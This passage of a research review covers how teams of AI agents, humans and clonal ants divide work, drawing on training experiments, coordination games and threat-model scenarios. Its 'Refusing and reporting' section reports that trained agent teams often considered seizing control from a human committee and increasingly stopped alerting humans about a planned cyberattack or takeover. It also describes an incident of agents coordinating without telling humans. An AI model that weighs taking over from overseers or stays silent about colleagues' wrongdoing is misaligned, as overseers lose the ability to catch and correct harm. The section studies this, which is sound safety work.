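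**Coordination.** Larger teams spent more of their working time on coordination, such as sending messages and reading the board. The share was 12% when teams could hire one specialist and 30% when they could hire eight. If every agent kept in touch with every other, this share would be c(n − 1), where n is the number of agents and c is the share of an agent's time that each contact takes. If agents communicated only along the branches of a hierarchy, the average share would be 2c(n − 1)/n, which levels off as the team grows.

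Zarov and colleagues found that the hierarchy formula fits much better. With c = 0.162, it predicts 16% for two agents and 29% for nine, compared with observed shares of 12% and 29%. It fits better even though most of the specialists' direct contact was with each other, which took up to 12% of their time in larger teams, while coordinating with the chief agent took at most about 3%.

### One agent with equal tokens

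More agents write more tokens, so a team could do better than a lone agent simply because it does more thinking. Zarov and colleagues controlled for this in two ways. In the first, a lone agent couldn't submit its answer until it had written as many tokens as the team with up to eight hires. In the second, eight agents worked separately on the same task, and another copy of the model chose one of their answers. These are five of the 14 benchmarks with both comparisons:

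| Benchmark | One agent | Team of up to eight hires | One agent, equal tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Web search (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Hard programming tasks (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

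On the 11 benchmarks where the team beat one agent, the equal-token agent achieved about four fifths of the team's gain. This selection favors the team because it includes only benchmarks the team won. Averaged over all 14 benchmarks, the team led the equal-token agent by about 0.4 percentage points and the eight separate agents by about 0.8.

The pattern across tasks makes sense. The team did better than either alternative on JobBench, where agents can split up the work. In web search, one of eight separate attempts often finds the answer, and the copy that chooses among them can recognize it. The smaller differences matter little. The programming benchmark had only 51 tasks, and the team solved just two fewer than a single agent.

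The team's main advantage was speed. On average, an equal-token agent took about three times as long as the team, and the eight separate agents took about 1.8 times as long. A proof took the team 48 minutes and the equal-token agent 132. These times are calculated from a fixed writing speed of 50 tokens per second and exclude time spent waiting for the computer. We would expect a gain of this kind from Amdahl's law, and the designers rewarded speed by setting a deadline.

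Hiring more specialists also brought diminishing returns. Across long tasks, lines of code grew roughly as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much code as one. In open-ended projects the exponent was 0.66, which gives about 3.9 times as much. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, though, and N leaves out the chief agent, which makes the returns look worse than they are.

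Training seems to matter for teamwork. Two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, used the same hiring system without having trained in it. Each did worse as a team than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, while Avalon-M1-Mini did better as a team on 12. But about 90% of Avalon-M1-Mini's training tokens came from team attempts, so it had less practice working alone. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained alone for as long on the same tasks, which Zarov and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to train.

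*s³* (2026) trains copies of one language model on the same team reward, without prescribing roles or communication structures. The trained teams outperformed the best of N solo attempts by models trained alone with a matching number of attempts and the same token allowance per agent. This is stronger evidence that training on a shared reward can teach useful coordination, although a better score does not show that the agents took on different roles.

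### Games and scenarios outside the training

Zarov and colleagues also tested Avalon-M1-Mini in situations it had not trained on, to see whether a shared reward had made it more cooperative in general. They used versions saved at different points in training.

In the *stag hunt*, eight players each choose stag or hare in each of three rounds. Hare guarantees 4 points, and stag earns more, but only if at least six players choose it. The share of stag choices fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. If every player had independently chosen stag 56% of the time, groups would have averaged only about 0.7 successful rounds. So the choices were clustered, and some groups probably kept choosing stag while others switched to hare.

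The share of agents whose reasoning mentioned the safety of the guaranteed points rose from 84% to at least 96%, while openly self-interested reasoning did not increase. The agents seem to have become less willing to rely on teammates. Similarly, in a game where players contribute to a common pot, players at update 100 contributed an average of 81% of what they had, but by the end they contributed about half. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed above 90% throughout.

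Agents spent 56% of their tokens (here, the game's currency) against a rival group at update 50. That share fell to about 2% around update 150, then rose to 10–12% by the end. Agents kept most of the tokens they saved, and never put more than 1% of their tokens into the pool that would have helped both groups.

Another scenario poses the problem of dividing jobs among identical agents. Eight crew members are running out of air, and two have to leave so that the other six can survive. Early in training, too many left, with 0.73 unnecessary deaths per run at update 50, compared with 0.03 to 0.30 from update 150 on. In 2 of 30 runs of the final version, too few left. The crew drew lots to break the tie, but the result wasn't binding. Most of those drawn refused to go, and nobody went in their place.

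### Refusing and reporting

Zarov and colleagues used three more scenarios to test what agents do when they come across something harmful. They modeled these on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated over an improvised message board and none alerted a human. They ran each scenario 30 times on each of ten saved versions, for a total of 300 runs and 2,400 agents in the takeover scenario.

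| Scenario | Harmful act | Reports to humans, update 50 | Reports to humans, update 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could take control from a human committee | No agent did it | 100% of runs | at most 7% of runs |
| Engineers must sign a false safety report | At least 99% refused | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |
| Other agents push for a cyberattack | No agent joined in | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |

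Refusal persisted, but reporting dropped and stayed low in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios. For the false safety report, reporting fell to 36–38% and then recovered, and the overall change was not statistically significant. Zero reports in 30 runs is still consistent with a true reporting rate of up to about 11%, but the drop from 77% is far too large to be due to chance.

The agents mostly still recognized that something was wrong. In the takeover scenario, between 88% and 98% of them considered taking control when reasoning, but none took it. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluators in 90% or more of runs until the last version, where this fell to 70%.

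Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the team, but they stress that their experiments do not isolate the cause. Without a model trained alone on the same tasks, we can't tell whether the shared reward or reinforcement learning in general is responsible. They also cite work in which single agents reported wrongdoing less often when tasks were more complex. Running the three scenarios with a lone agent from each saved version would help. If the lone agents also stopped reporting, teammates waiting for each other to speak up could not be the whole explanation.

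### Separate adapters on Cleanup

Avalon-M1-Mini's chief agents assign jobs, while the Cleanup agents with separate adapters in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* split into eaters and cleaners without any agent assigning those roles.

Whether this counts as cooperation depends on how the reward was assigned. The agents had separate adapters but shared one reward, the total number of apples the team ate. Training applied that number to every agent's decisions, so a cleaner that ate nothing learned from the same score as an agent that ate 60 apples. If each agent had instead been rewarded only for the apples it ate, the result would resemble the arrangement of Radke and colleagues, in which five individuals exploited one cleaner.

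The split greatly improved results. Teams with separate adapters averaged about 93 apples per round, while a team with one shared adapter averaged 0.1. The shared-adapter team reached about 55 apples in some training rounds, when its common behavior happened to suit the situation, but it could not sustain this.

This seems to conflict with the experiments of Fu and colleagues, in which agents with shared weights could specialize if they had an identity input. The prompts printed in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* include each agent's number, so the shared adapter probably had an identity input too. Perhaps the number is too small a detail in a long prompt to become a role when training uses only four attempts per update. The specialists in Avalon-M1-Mini's teams also share weights, but their prompts describe their jobs. The adapter comparison also used only one training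 run for each arrangement, so it doesn't show that shared weights generally prevent language models from taking on roles.

Separate adapters were not enough to produce the roles either. The small models chose from a menu of currently possible actions, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a particular patch of dirt, and a program carried out the steps. When the models instead wrote similar commands freely, all seven agents ate apples, and the team averaged about 60 with very large swings between rounds. The menu did not assign anyone to clean, but it made cleaning one of a few clearly separate choices. The roles therefore came partly from the design of the menu, which was the work of people and a larger language model.

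Two agents also cooked in an Overcooked kitchen where each half had everything needed to make soup. One chose to load onions about 69% of the time and also did every later step, while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. They never passed each other anything. The researchers had each agent cook alone to find out whether they needed each other. One delivered four soups and the other delivered two, so both had learned the whole recipe.

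The pair averaged 6.8 deliveries, more than either cook managed alone and close to the sum of their solo scores. If those numbers come from comparable runs, the second cook was probably contributing something. The researchers describe the pair as one worker and one idler, but "two cooks working separately" may be a better description.

The same test gave the opposite result in a kitchen where one side had the ingredients and the other had the pots. The agents averaged 7.6 deliveries together, but neither delivered any alone because the layout made it impossible. This shows that the trained agents cooperated, but their division of labor came from the layout, since an agent that can't reach a pot can't use it.

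### Teams without joint training

If language models already know about human jobs, they might divide their work without training as a team. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested this with a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

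Identical behavior fails in this game. If ten agents always guess the same number, their total is always a multiple of ten. For a target of 234, they could alternate forever between all guessing 23 (total 230, too low) and all guessing 24 (total 240, too high). To reach 234, four have to guess 24 while six guess 23. The agents need to behave differently from one another without anyone telling them how.

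In preliminary tests with the model GPT-4.1, Riedl ran 7,150 games with 3 to 15 agents. Each extra agent reduced the odds of winning by about 8%, so the odds for 15 agents were about 37% of those for 3. Raising the model's temperature from 0 to 1, which makes its output more random, increased the odds by about 50%. Randomness probably helped break the tie, as in the game with two jobs.

The main experiment used groups of ten and compared three kinds of prompt. The first only explained the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

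Riedl tested for lasting differences by checking whether a statistical model of the guesses fits better when each agent has its own typical level. If one agent consistently guesses above its equal share and another consistently guesses below, each has something like a role. To test whether agents complement each other, he measured *synergy*, information that several agents provide only together. Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1 at random, and the outcome is whether their picks match. Either pick alone gives no information about the outcome, but both together determine it. He then shuffled the records, either mixing up which agent made which guess or shifting the agents' guesses in time relative to each other, and checked how much of the pattern remained.

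Groups with the plain prompt showed synergy over time but little coordination toward the target. Personas produced stable differences between agents. Only groups that were also told to think about others combined stable differences with contributions that complemented each other toward the goal.

Personas work much like an identity input, so the resulting roles can still be emergent even though the designers supplied the difference between agents. The game is a poor test of whether a team is useful, because a single agent could find the target by repeatedly halving the range. Riedl does not claim that teams do better than one agent.

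Larger untrained teams can also organize themselves. According to Zarov and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes a team of a hundred agents that had only messaging tools. When the agents wrote mathematics in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, about a dozen helpers became sub-leads between the lead agent and the rest. The same model's team stayed flat on a task that involved building a knowledge base. A middle layer can therefore form without reinforcement learning on a team reward, which weakens the case that the shared reward taught Avalon-M1-Mini to hire leads.

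The difference between the two tasks fits the theory that the best division of labor depends on the work. Teams on 24-hour tasks in the same system card scored higher as they grew from one agent to a hundred, but each added agent helped less. Zarov and colleagues describe a project in which sixteen agents coordinated through a shared task list. The agents knew a lot about how people divide software projects, but they stopped gaining from parallel work when they all ran into the same bug, because that left only one job to do at the time.

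## Experiments with people and ants

Riedl's guessing game for language models closely resembles one that psychologists had already given to students. Games like this show how people divide work when they can't talk to each other, while other studies measure what teams gain from knowing each other's skills. Ants are a simpler case, because near-identical workers of one species take on different jobs without training or instructions.

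### Making numbers add up

Roberts and Goldstone (2011), in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, put 106 students into 18 groups of 2 to 17. A computer picked a target between 51 and 100, and each student typed a number from 0 to 50 without talking to the others. The group won when the numbers added up to the target. After every round, all members saw the same feedback. They learned whether the total was too high or too low and, in half of the games, by how much. Each group played ten games of up to 15 rounds.

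This is about as close to a shared reward as an experiment with people gets. The students earned course credit however they played, and their only other incentive was that the whole group would finish sooner if it solved the games quickly, so nobody could do well at a teammate's expense.

Suppose four players are 12 short of the target. If each adds 12, they overshoot by 36, and if each adds 3, they win. If they are 13 short, each has to add 3 and exactly one has to add 1 more, so they need to break a tie like the one between two jobs. If each player adds the extra 1 with a probability of a quarter, exactly one does so about 42% of the time. It would be simpler for one player to make the whole correction, but then the group has to settle who that player is.

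Here are the average numbers of rounds the groups needed:

| Group size | Told how far off they were | Told only "too high" or "too low" |
|---|---|---|
| Small (2 or 3) | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Medium (4 to 7) | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| Large (10 to 17) | 11.1 | 12.0 |

Larger groups swung further past the target and took longer, although in principle the errors of a large group could cancel out. Groups of all sizes got faster with practice.

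Large groups coped by having a smaller share of their members change their numbers in each round than small groups did. As a game went on, each member's reactions became more consistent, so that some kept making corrections while others hardly changed their numbers. In interviews afterwards, many members of large groups said they had stopped reacting near the target because they assumed someone else would. If everybody thinks this way, the group gets stuck. At least one person in each large group had also tried to offset the overreaction they expected from the others, and Roberts and Goldstone calculated that the groups would have been faster without this.

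The evidence that these roles helped is weaker. Large groups solved a game faster when their members differed more in how strongly they reacted, but there were only four such groups. The measure may also be biased. A member's average reaction over three rounds depends more on luck than an average over twelve, so members would seem to differ more in short games even if they all followed the same rule. This bias can't explain everything, because small groups also got faster with practice, yet their members became more alike.

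To find a rule that reproduces the students' behavior, Roberts and Goldstone simulated groups of the same sizes in the games with less feedback. All the simulated players moved in the direction that the message called for, and the rules differed in how they chose the size of each step:

| Rule for the size of a step | Average rounds |
|---|---|
| Pick a new random size every round | 13.6 |
| Pick a new random size, but make steps smaller as the game goes on | 12.8 |
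| Keep your own size, and shrink it at random moments | 12.0 |
| Keep your own size, and shrink it only when the message flips | 10.3 |
| The students | 10.5 |

The fourth rule works because players take small steps only once the group is close to the target. Suppose two players are 24 short, and one moves by 8 and the other by 2. After three rounds they are 6 over, and the message flips to "too high". If they shrink their steps to 5 and 1, they hit the target in the next round. The students did something similar, cutting their reactions by 1.55 on average when the message flipped and by only 0.11 when it stayed the same.

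Roberts and Goldstone chose between the rules by how long groups took to win, so the result is good evidence about how people adjust but weaker evidence about roles. The rule they chose does contain a possible source of roles. Each simulated player draws a step size at random early in the game and keeps it until the message flips, so a player who draws a small step keeps reacting weakly. A chance difference becomes a lasting one, much as it did when the two learners with slightly different probabilities ended up in different jobs.

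### Splitting a search

In the number game, members can only guess what their teammates are doing. Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone (2021), in *Self-organized division of cognitive labor*, gave players slightly more information. Ninety students formed 45 pairs, and each pair played 60 rounds on a grid of 64 tiles. In half of the rounds, on average, a unicorn was hidden under one tile. Both players opened tiles at the same time and then reported whether there was a unicorn. They couldn't talk, but each could see the other's answer and any tile that both had opened.

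A correct answer earned 32 points and a wrong one lost 64. Each player also lost a point for every tile that both opened. Two players who each searched the entire grid would answer correctly but each score −32, while two who searched different halves and trusted each other's answers would each score 32.

Each player had an individual score, but the penalty for overlap was the same for both, so their scores differed only if one answered "present" and the other "absent". This was close to a shared reward, and neither player gained by leaving the other with a worse search.

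Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone measured the division of labor as the number of tiles opened by exactly one player, divided by 64. A perfect split scores 1. Two players who each opened a random half of the grid would score 0.5 on average, since there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them opened any given tile. The pairs averaged 0.36 in the first round and 0.74 in the last, counting only rounds without a unicorn, where players had no reason to stop early.

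Of the 45 pairs, 26 split the grid successfully, usually settling on a split around round 20 and never before round 11. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to divide 64 tiles between two people, but the pairs with stable splits used only four: left and right, top and bottom, inside and outside, and all and nothing. Each of these is a *convention*, a way of splitting the work that a team has settled on from several equally good ones. No player searched one of the halves until round 4.

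One odd case is the split into all and nothing, where one player opens the whole grid and the other copies the answer. The players clearly have different roles, but only one of them is working. The pair still gets a perfect 1 and full points, because opening a tile carries no penalty unless the partner opens it too.

Players tended to repeat what had worked. After scores of 29 or more, they opened nearly the same tiles in the next round 79% of the time, compared with 16% after middling scores and 25% after low ones. Partners who had overlapped a lot did best when one kept the same tiles and the other moved. Crawford and Haller's work on repeated games had shown that this is an efficient way to coordinate, but the strategy doesn't specify who should stay. In the unicorn game, players whose tiles already looked like one half of the grid were more likely to stay.

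Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone tested three models, each adding a rule to the one before:

1. Players prefer some regions to others, whatever happens.
2. They also repeat a recognizable region after a good score.
3. They also move toward a region if their last search resembled it, or if the overlap with their partner resembled the opposite region.

The third model fitted best, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. With its fitted values, a player has about a 0.3% chance of choosing the left half after a poor round that resembled no particular pattern. If the player's own tiles and the overlap together point clearly enough to the left half, the chance rises to about a third. Once a player has searched the left half and scored above 15, the chance of repeating it is about 98%. These figures are rough, because the fitting method had trouble recovering this model's parameters from simulated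 data, and they leave out small slips. The students also spent more time half-coordinated than any of the models did.

Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues (2024) review both games and a third, Battles of the Exes, in *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups*. As Goldstone (2020) describes the third game, two players each move toward a high payoff or a low one, and neither earns anything if they choose the same one. Its payoffs are the least like a shared reward of the three, because one player always earns more than the other when they coordinate.

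The review names five processes that models of roles should include: communication, adaptation to feedback, repulsion, planning at several levels, and modeling other people's intentions. Goldstone and colleagues suggest that roles emerge when each member adjusts to complement what they expect the others to do. The best rule for the number game doesn't need such expectations, because its players react only to the group's total. The unicorn model relies on them only a little, since a player uses the overlap as a clue to where the partner is searching. Expectations may well influence people in these games, as the interviews suggest, but simple reactions can explain much of what they did.

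### Teams that know each other

The students in these games had little shared history. People who have worked together longer can learn who is good at what. In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner called the resulting system *transactive memory*, in which members of a group remember different things and know who remembers what. For example, if one partner in a couple keeps track of birthdays and the other of bills, neither has to remember both, as long as each knows whom to ask. Transactive memory combines a division of labor with *partner models*, meaning information about what a particular teammate can do, knows or will do next.

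In *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (1991), Wegner, Erber and Raymond gave a memory task to dating couples and to pairs of strangers drawn from different couples. The couples remembered more than the strangers when each pair could divide the material as they liked, but less when the experimenters assigned each person topics to remember. The assignment probably clashed with the division the couples already had, so a convention that helps a team when its members divide the work themselves can hurt it when someone else assigns the roles.

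Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) studied the same idea in work groups, in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*. They taught people to assemble transistor radios, training some alone and others in groups of three. A week later, the trained groups worked together again, while the people who had trained alone worked in new groups of three. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. On videotape, their members specialized in remembering different parts of the job, coordinated more smoothly and trusted each other's knowledge more. These signs of transactive memory statistically accounted for most of the advantage.

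Training in a group might also have helped by teaching people how to work in groups generally, or by making them like each other more. In a follow-up, Moreland, Argote and Krishnan (1996) added two kinds of group. In one, people trained alone and then did a team-building exercise together. In the other, people trained in groups, but the researchers reshuffled them into new groups before the test, which is the human counterpart of cross-play. Only the groups that trained together and stayed intact did better than groups of people who had trained alone, so the benefit was tied to particular teammates.

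A third experiment suggests that the intact groups had learned who was good at what. Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000) trained people alone and then gave them written information about each other's skills. These groups did about as well as groups that had trained together. So people may not need much shared practice if they can learn about each other's skills some other way.

All members of a group worked on the same radio, so they shared the result. But they could talk while they worked, unlike the players of the number game, and no reward signal shaped their behavior over thousands of attempts. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the value of knowing your teammates than about how roles arise from a shared score.

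In *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009) studied software projects at an Indian company. They measured a team's familiarity as the average number of times each pair of members had worked together before. In a team of three, if Ana and Ben have shared two earlier projects, Ana and Chen one, and Ben and Chen none, the team's familiarity is (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1.

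Teams whose members were more familiar with one another performed better. The members' years in a particular role also predicted performance, but their years at the company did not consistently do so. In a 2013 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, Huckman and Staats reported that a 50% increase in familiarity went with 19% fewer defects and 30% smaller deviations from the budget.

These teams were not assigned at random, so managers may have kept good teams together, which would make familiarity look more useful than it is. The company also chose the role titles, and members had their own salaries and careers as well as a shared project. Still, the finding that experience in a role and experience with teammates both matter suggests that specialists can take only some of what they learn to their next team.

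### Near-identical ants

Researchers can use clonal raider ants to study specialization among workers that barely differ from one another. The colonies have no queen, and all the workers can reproduce without mating, so the members of a colony are genetically almost identical. Researchers can also collect workers of the same age.

Ulrich, Saragosti and colleagues (2018), in *Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour at the onset of group living*, used this species to ask how large a group has to be before its members specialize. They marked the ants with paint and tracked colonies of 1 to 16 workers with cameras. They define a group as having a division of labor when individuals differ in how often they do each task and each individual is consistent over time, which is close to what this report calls roles.

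A division of labor appeared in colonies of only six ants and became stronger as colonies grew. Larger colonies also kept their conditions more stable and produced more offspring per ant. The researchers' model suggests that the stability came mostly from group size itself and less from the division of labor.

The researchers had expected ants to need social interactions to specialize. But a well-known model without such interactions reproduced their results, as Yuko Ulrich recounts in *The emergence of division of labor among clonal ants*.

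**The response-threshold model.** Each task gives off a signal that grows as the task goes undone, such as the hunger of larvae. Each ant has a threshold for each task, and the lower the threshold, the more sensitive the ant is to that signal. The probability that a resting ant starts the task is

P = s^η / (s^η + θ^η)

where s is the strength of the signal, θ is the ant's threshold and η determines how sharply the ant responds. Once an ant works on the task, the signal weakens. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg proposed the version with fixed thresholds, according to *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers*.

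Suppose two ants have foraging thresholds of 10 and 20, and η is 7. When the signal reaches 10, the first ant has a 50% chance of starting to forage and the second has less than a 1% chance. The first ant usually goes and brings back food, which weakens the signal before it gets strong enough for the second to respond. The second ant rarely forages, although it is able to. A modest difference in sensitivity therefore leads to a large difference in how much each ant forages.

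The model may also explain why group size matters. In each step, the signal rises by δ and falls by α times the share of the colony doing the task, where α is how efficiently the ants work. If δ is 0.6 and α is 2, the signal is steady when 30% of the colony is working. In a colony of ten, that is three ants. In a colony of two, it is 0.6 of an ant, so the signal can't stay steady. It falls by 0.4 when one ant works and rises by 0.6 when neither does. If the sensitive ant is busy with another task, the signal keeps rising until the less sensitive ant responds. In larger colonies, another sensitive ant is more likely to be free, so the less sensitive ones can keep to other tasks.

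The model takes the thresholds as given, so it explains how small differences between ants grow into roles, but not why ants with the same genes and age differ in the first place. Later work on the same species supports the general pattern. In *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that near-identical workers also divide the work of defending the colony, more so in larger colonies, and think differences in thresholds are the likely cause.

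The ants' interests resemble those of a team with a shared reward because the workers are almost genetically identical, so anything that helps one of them reproduce spreads nearly the same genes as the others carry. But no ant receives a score and changes its behavior to raise it. If a reward shaped their thresholds, it did so through natural selection over many generations, whereas a learning team adjusts during training. In the model, the ants use only the information in the signal and don't need to know anything about their nestmates.

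### When thresholds are not enough

The model had succeeded with identical ants, but it was still unclear whether it could predict the behavior of mixed colonies. Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues tested this in 120 colonies of 8 or 16 workers (*Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor in social insects*, 2021). Some colonies had only one type of ant, and others had equal numbers of two types that differed in genotype, age or size.

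For types that differed only in their thresholds, the model predicted that all colonies would do the same amount of each task on average, since they had the same needs. Mixed colonies would have a stronger division of labor. The two types would also behave more differently when they lived together, because the more sensitive type would take over the task.

The researchers measured how far each ant ranged from the center of its usual area, which shows roughly how much time it spent away from the nest. Colonies of one genotype, B, stayed away from the nest more than colonies of the other, A, which contradicts the first prediction. Mixed colonies didn't always have a stronger division of labor, which contradicts the second. The third held in only one of the three comparisons:

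| Types in the mixed colony | Effect of living together |
|---|---|
| Genotypes A and B | Behaved more alike |
| Workers about one month and three months old | No detectable change |
| Regular workers and larger ones | Behaved more differently |

Ulrich and colleagues found that different levels of efficiency could explain why the two genotypes became more alike when they lived together, even if the ants didn't copy or notice each other. Suppose δ is again 0.6, and one type works with an efficiency of 2 and the other with 4.5. In colonies of a single type, the less efficient ants have to spend 30% of their time on the task, and the more efficient ones about 13%. If the types live together in equal numbers and have the same thresholds, they respond to the same signal equally often. Their average efficiency is 3.25, so both types spend about 18% of their time on the task.

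The needs of the larvae also matter. At δ = 1.3, the less efficient ants would have to spend 65% of their time on each of two tasks, so a colony made up only of them cannot keep up. Adding this difference in demand to the model reproduced the result for one pair of colonies, in which mixing changed the behavior of A workers more than that of B workers. Differences in thresholds make the two types' behavior diverge and differences in efficiency make it converge, so the balance between them can produce all three rows of the table.

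A model with more adjustable quantities fits more patterns almost automatically, and the match was qualitative. Ulrich and colleagues did not measure the ants' thresholds or efficiencies directly, and they present the mechanisms as candidates. Resource sharing is another candidate. In the simulations of *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour*, individuals come to specialize just by foraging when they are hungry and sharing what they find. In some versions of the threshold model, ants also become more sensitive to tasks they have already done, so practice would reinforce a role. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to measure how sensitive and how efficient individual ants are before they join a colony, and then see which ones take which jobs.

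## Do specialized teammates model one another?

Ants can divide their work by responding only to unfinished tasks, while transactive memory depends on people knowing what their partners know. A team whose members do complementary jobs could work either way, and its score doesn't show which.

### Habits, reactions and partner models

Suppose one hider always fetches the left box and its teammate always fetches the right one. There are at least three possible explanations:

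- **Habit.** Each hider goes to its own side whatever the other does, and training has made the two habits fit.
- **Reaction.** Each hider responds to the state of the world, for example by going for a box that nobody has moved yet.
- **Partner model.** Each hider acts on information about the other, such as which box it is likely to fetch.

All three produce the same behavior while the teammate acts as usual. They differ when it does something odd:

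| What the teammate does | Habit | Reaction | Partner model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the left box | Both go left, and the right box stays where it is | The hider goes right once the left box has moved | The hider turns right as soon as its teammate heads left |
| Stops halfway to the right box | The right box stays where it is | The hider comes back for the right box | The hider comes back, and starts sooner if this teammate has stopped before |
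| Fetches the right box, but slowly | The hider brings the left box and carries on | The hider may go for the right box too | The hider leaves the box to a teammate that has been slow before but always delivered |

Reacting to a teammate is hard to distinguish from modeling it, because the teammate's position is also part of the environment. A stricter test uses two teammates that look the same now but behaved differently earlier. An agent can treat them differently only if it remembers something about them.

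Teammates that trained together seldom surprise each other, so tests like these rarely happen by accident. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) suggest borrowing unit tests from software engineering. Designers would list unusual things a partner might do and unusual states the game might reach, then check whether the agent responds sensibly to each. Knott and colleagues built such tests for Overcooked-AI.

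Researchers can also train a small extra network, often called a *probe*, to predict something from the activity inside the agent's network. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the agent may not use it.

### What OpenAI Five's memory contained

Berner and colleagues attached small networks to each hero's memory and trained them to predict whether that hero would soon help destroy a given enemy building. Like the network that predicted net worth rank, these could only read the memory.

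*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) describes probes that predict future events from OpenAI Five's memory. The correct answer for a probe is 0 if the event never happens. Otherwise it is 1 just before the event and is multiplied by 1 − 1/900 for each earlier step. OpenAI Five acts 7.5 times a second, so the answer is about 0.78 when the event is 30 seconds away, 0.61 at 60 seconds and 0.47 at 90 seconds. In 1,000 self-play games, the probes could predict attacks on buildings 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and they predicted them earlier when given memories from later in training.

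In the first game against OG, the probes' predictions for two heroes rose as they attacked a tower. The predictions fell to zero when human players chased the heroes away, although computer-controlled creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later. The probes were therefore predicting what the heroes would do, not whether the tower would fall.

Each probe read one hero's memory to predict that hero's own part in an attack, so the results are not evidence that the heroes model their partners. When Raiman and colleagues drew all five heroes' predictions on one map, they could see early signs of a team attack and its target. But the researchers had combined the predictions themselves, and no single hero's memory had to contain the whole plan.

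To look for a partner model, researchers would have to use one hero's memory to predict what a teammate will do, then check whether a probe that sees only the current observations does just as well. The result would still be hard to interpret, because the five copies share weights, have nearly identical observations and pool some of their signals. One copy's memory might predict another's actions simply because both have processed the same information.

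Two of the other predictions involve other players. One is a hero's net worth rank, which depends on how much its teammates collect, but the line-up alone is a good guide to who will end up rich. The other, from one of Raiman and colleagues' probes, is when the enemy will destroy a building, which concerns opponents rather than teammates.

### Reading a teammate's target

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, studied three agents that had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Each agent saw where the landmarks and the other agents were, but had no memory of earlier moments. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict from one agent's network where each teammate would end up.

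The probe was right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It did better with the first layer of the agent's network than with the raw observations, so the network had made this information easier to read.

These results come from a modified version of the training, in which the designers shuffled the order of the agents every round so that no agent could count on a particular teammate going to a particular landmark. They made this change because ordinary training had produced specialists. In one run, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99% of the rounds in which the team covered all three landmarks. A probe that always predicted "landmark 3" would be right almost every time, even if the other agents' networks contained no information about agent 3.

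Matiisen and colleagues then paired each ordinary agent with two scripted partners that always went straight to fixed landmarks. The trained agent only had to take the one that was left. These are the success rates from the same run:

| | Landmark 1 free | Landmark 2 free | Landmark 3 free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2 | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3 | 5% | 2% | 78% |

The three trained agents together succeeded 48% of the time. With scripted partners, each agent did better than that when its favorite landmark was free, but agent 3 almost always failed when its favorite was taken. Agent 3 could see the empty landmark and both partners, and would have done much better by reacting to them, so its behavior seems to be a habit. Agents 1 and 2 were more flexible about landmarks 1 and 2, which they had sometimes swapped in training.

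Agents that trained with shuffled teammates succeeded about as often with scripted partners as with each other. Preventing them from settling into a fixed division of labor therefore made them more adaptable.

### Partners of different speeds

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) tested whether a partner model can arise from the team's reward alone. A learning agent cooked in Overcooked-AI with trained partners that no longer changed. Each partner could put ingredients in the pot or serve soup, and had a separate speed for each job. For example, one might wait one step between actions when handling ingredients but nine when serving.

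The learning agent had a memory and received only the reward for the team's soups, apart from some extra reward for useful steps early in training. It couldn't see a partner's speeds directly, but an unusual extra action let it set which job the partner was doing. A good agent would find out which job each partner did faster and put the partner on that job.

The researchers compared this agent with three others:

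- one without memory
- one with memory that had trained with only a single partner
- one with memory that had trained with many partners but couldn't choose their jobs

The full agent earned more than both the agent without memory and the agent trained with a single partner, even with partners it had never met. It also matched partners more reliably to the job they did faster. An agent without memory sees only the current moment, which doesn't show how fast a partner is. The full agent's advantage is therefore hard to explain by habits or by reactions to the current state.

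Mon-Williams and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict each partner's speeds from the memory of each of the three agents that had one. At the start of a game, these probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. They improved as the game went on, and did best with the full agent and worst with the agent that couldn't choose its partner's job, even though that agent had met just as many kinds of partner. The researchers conclude that partner models emerge when agents can influence what their partners do.

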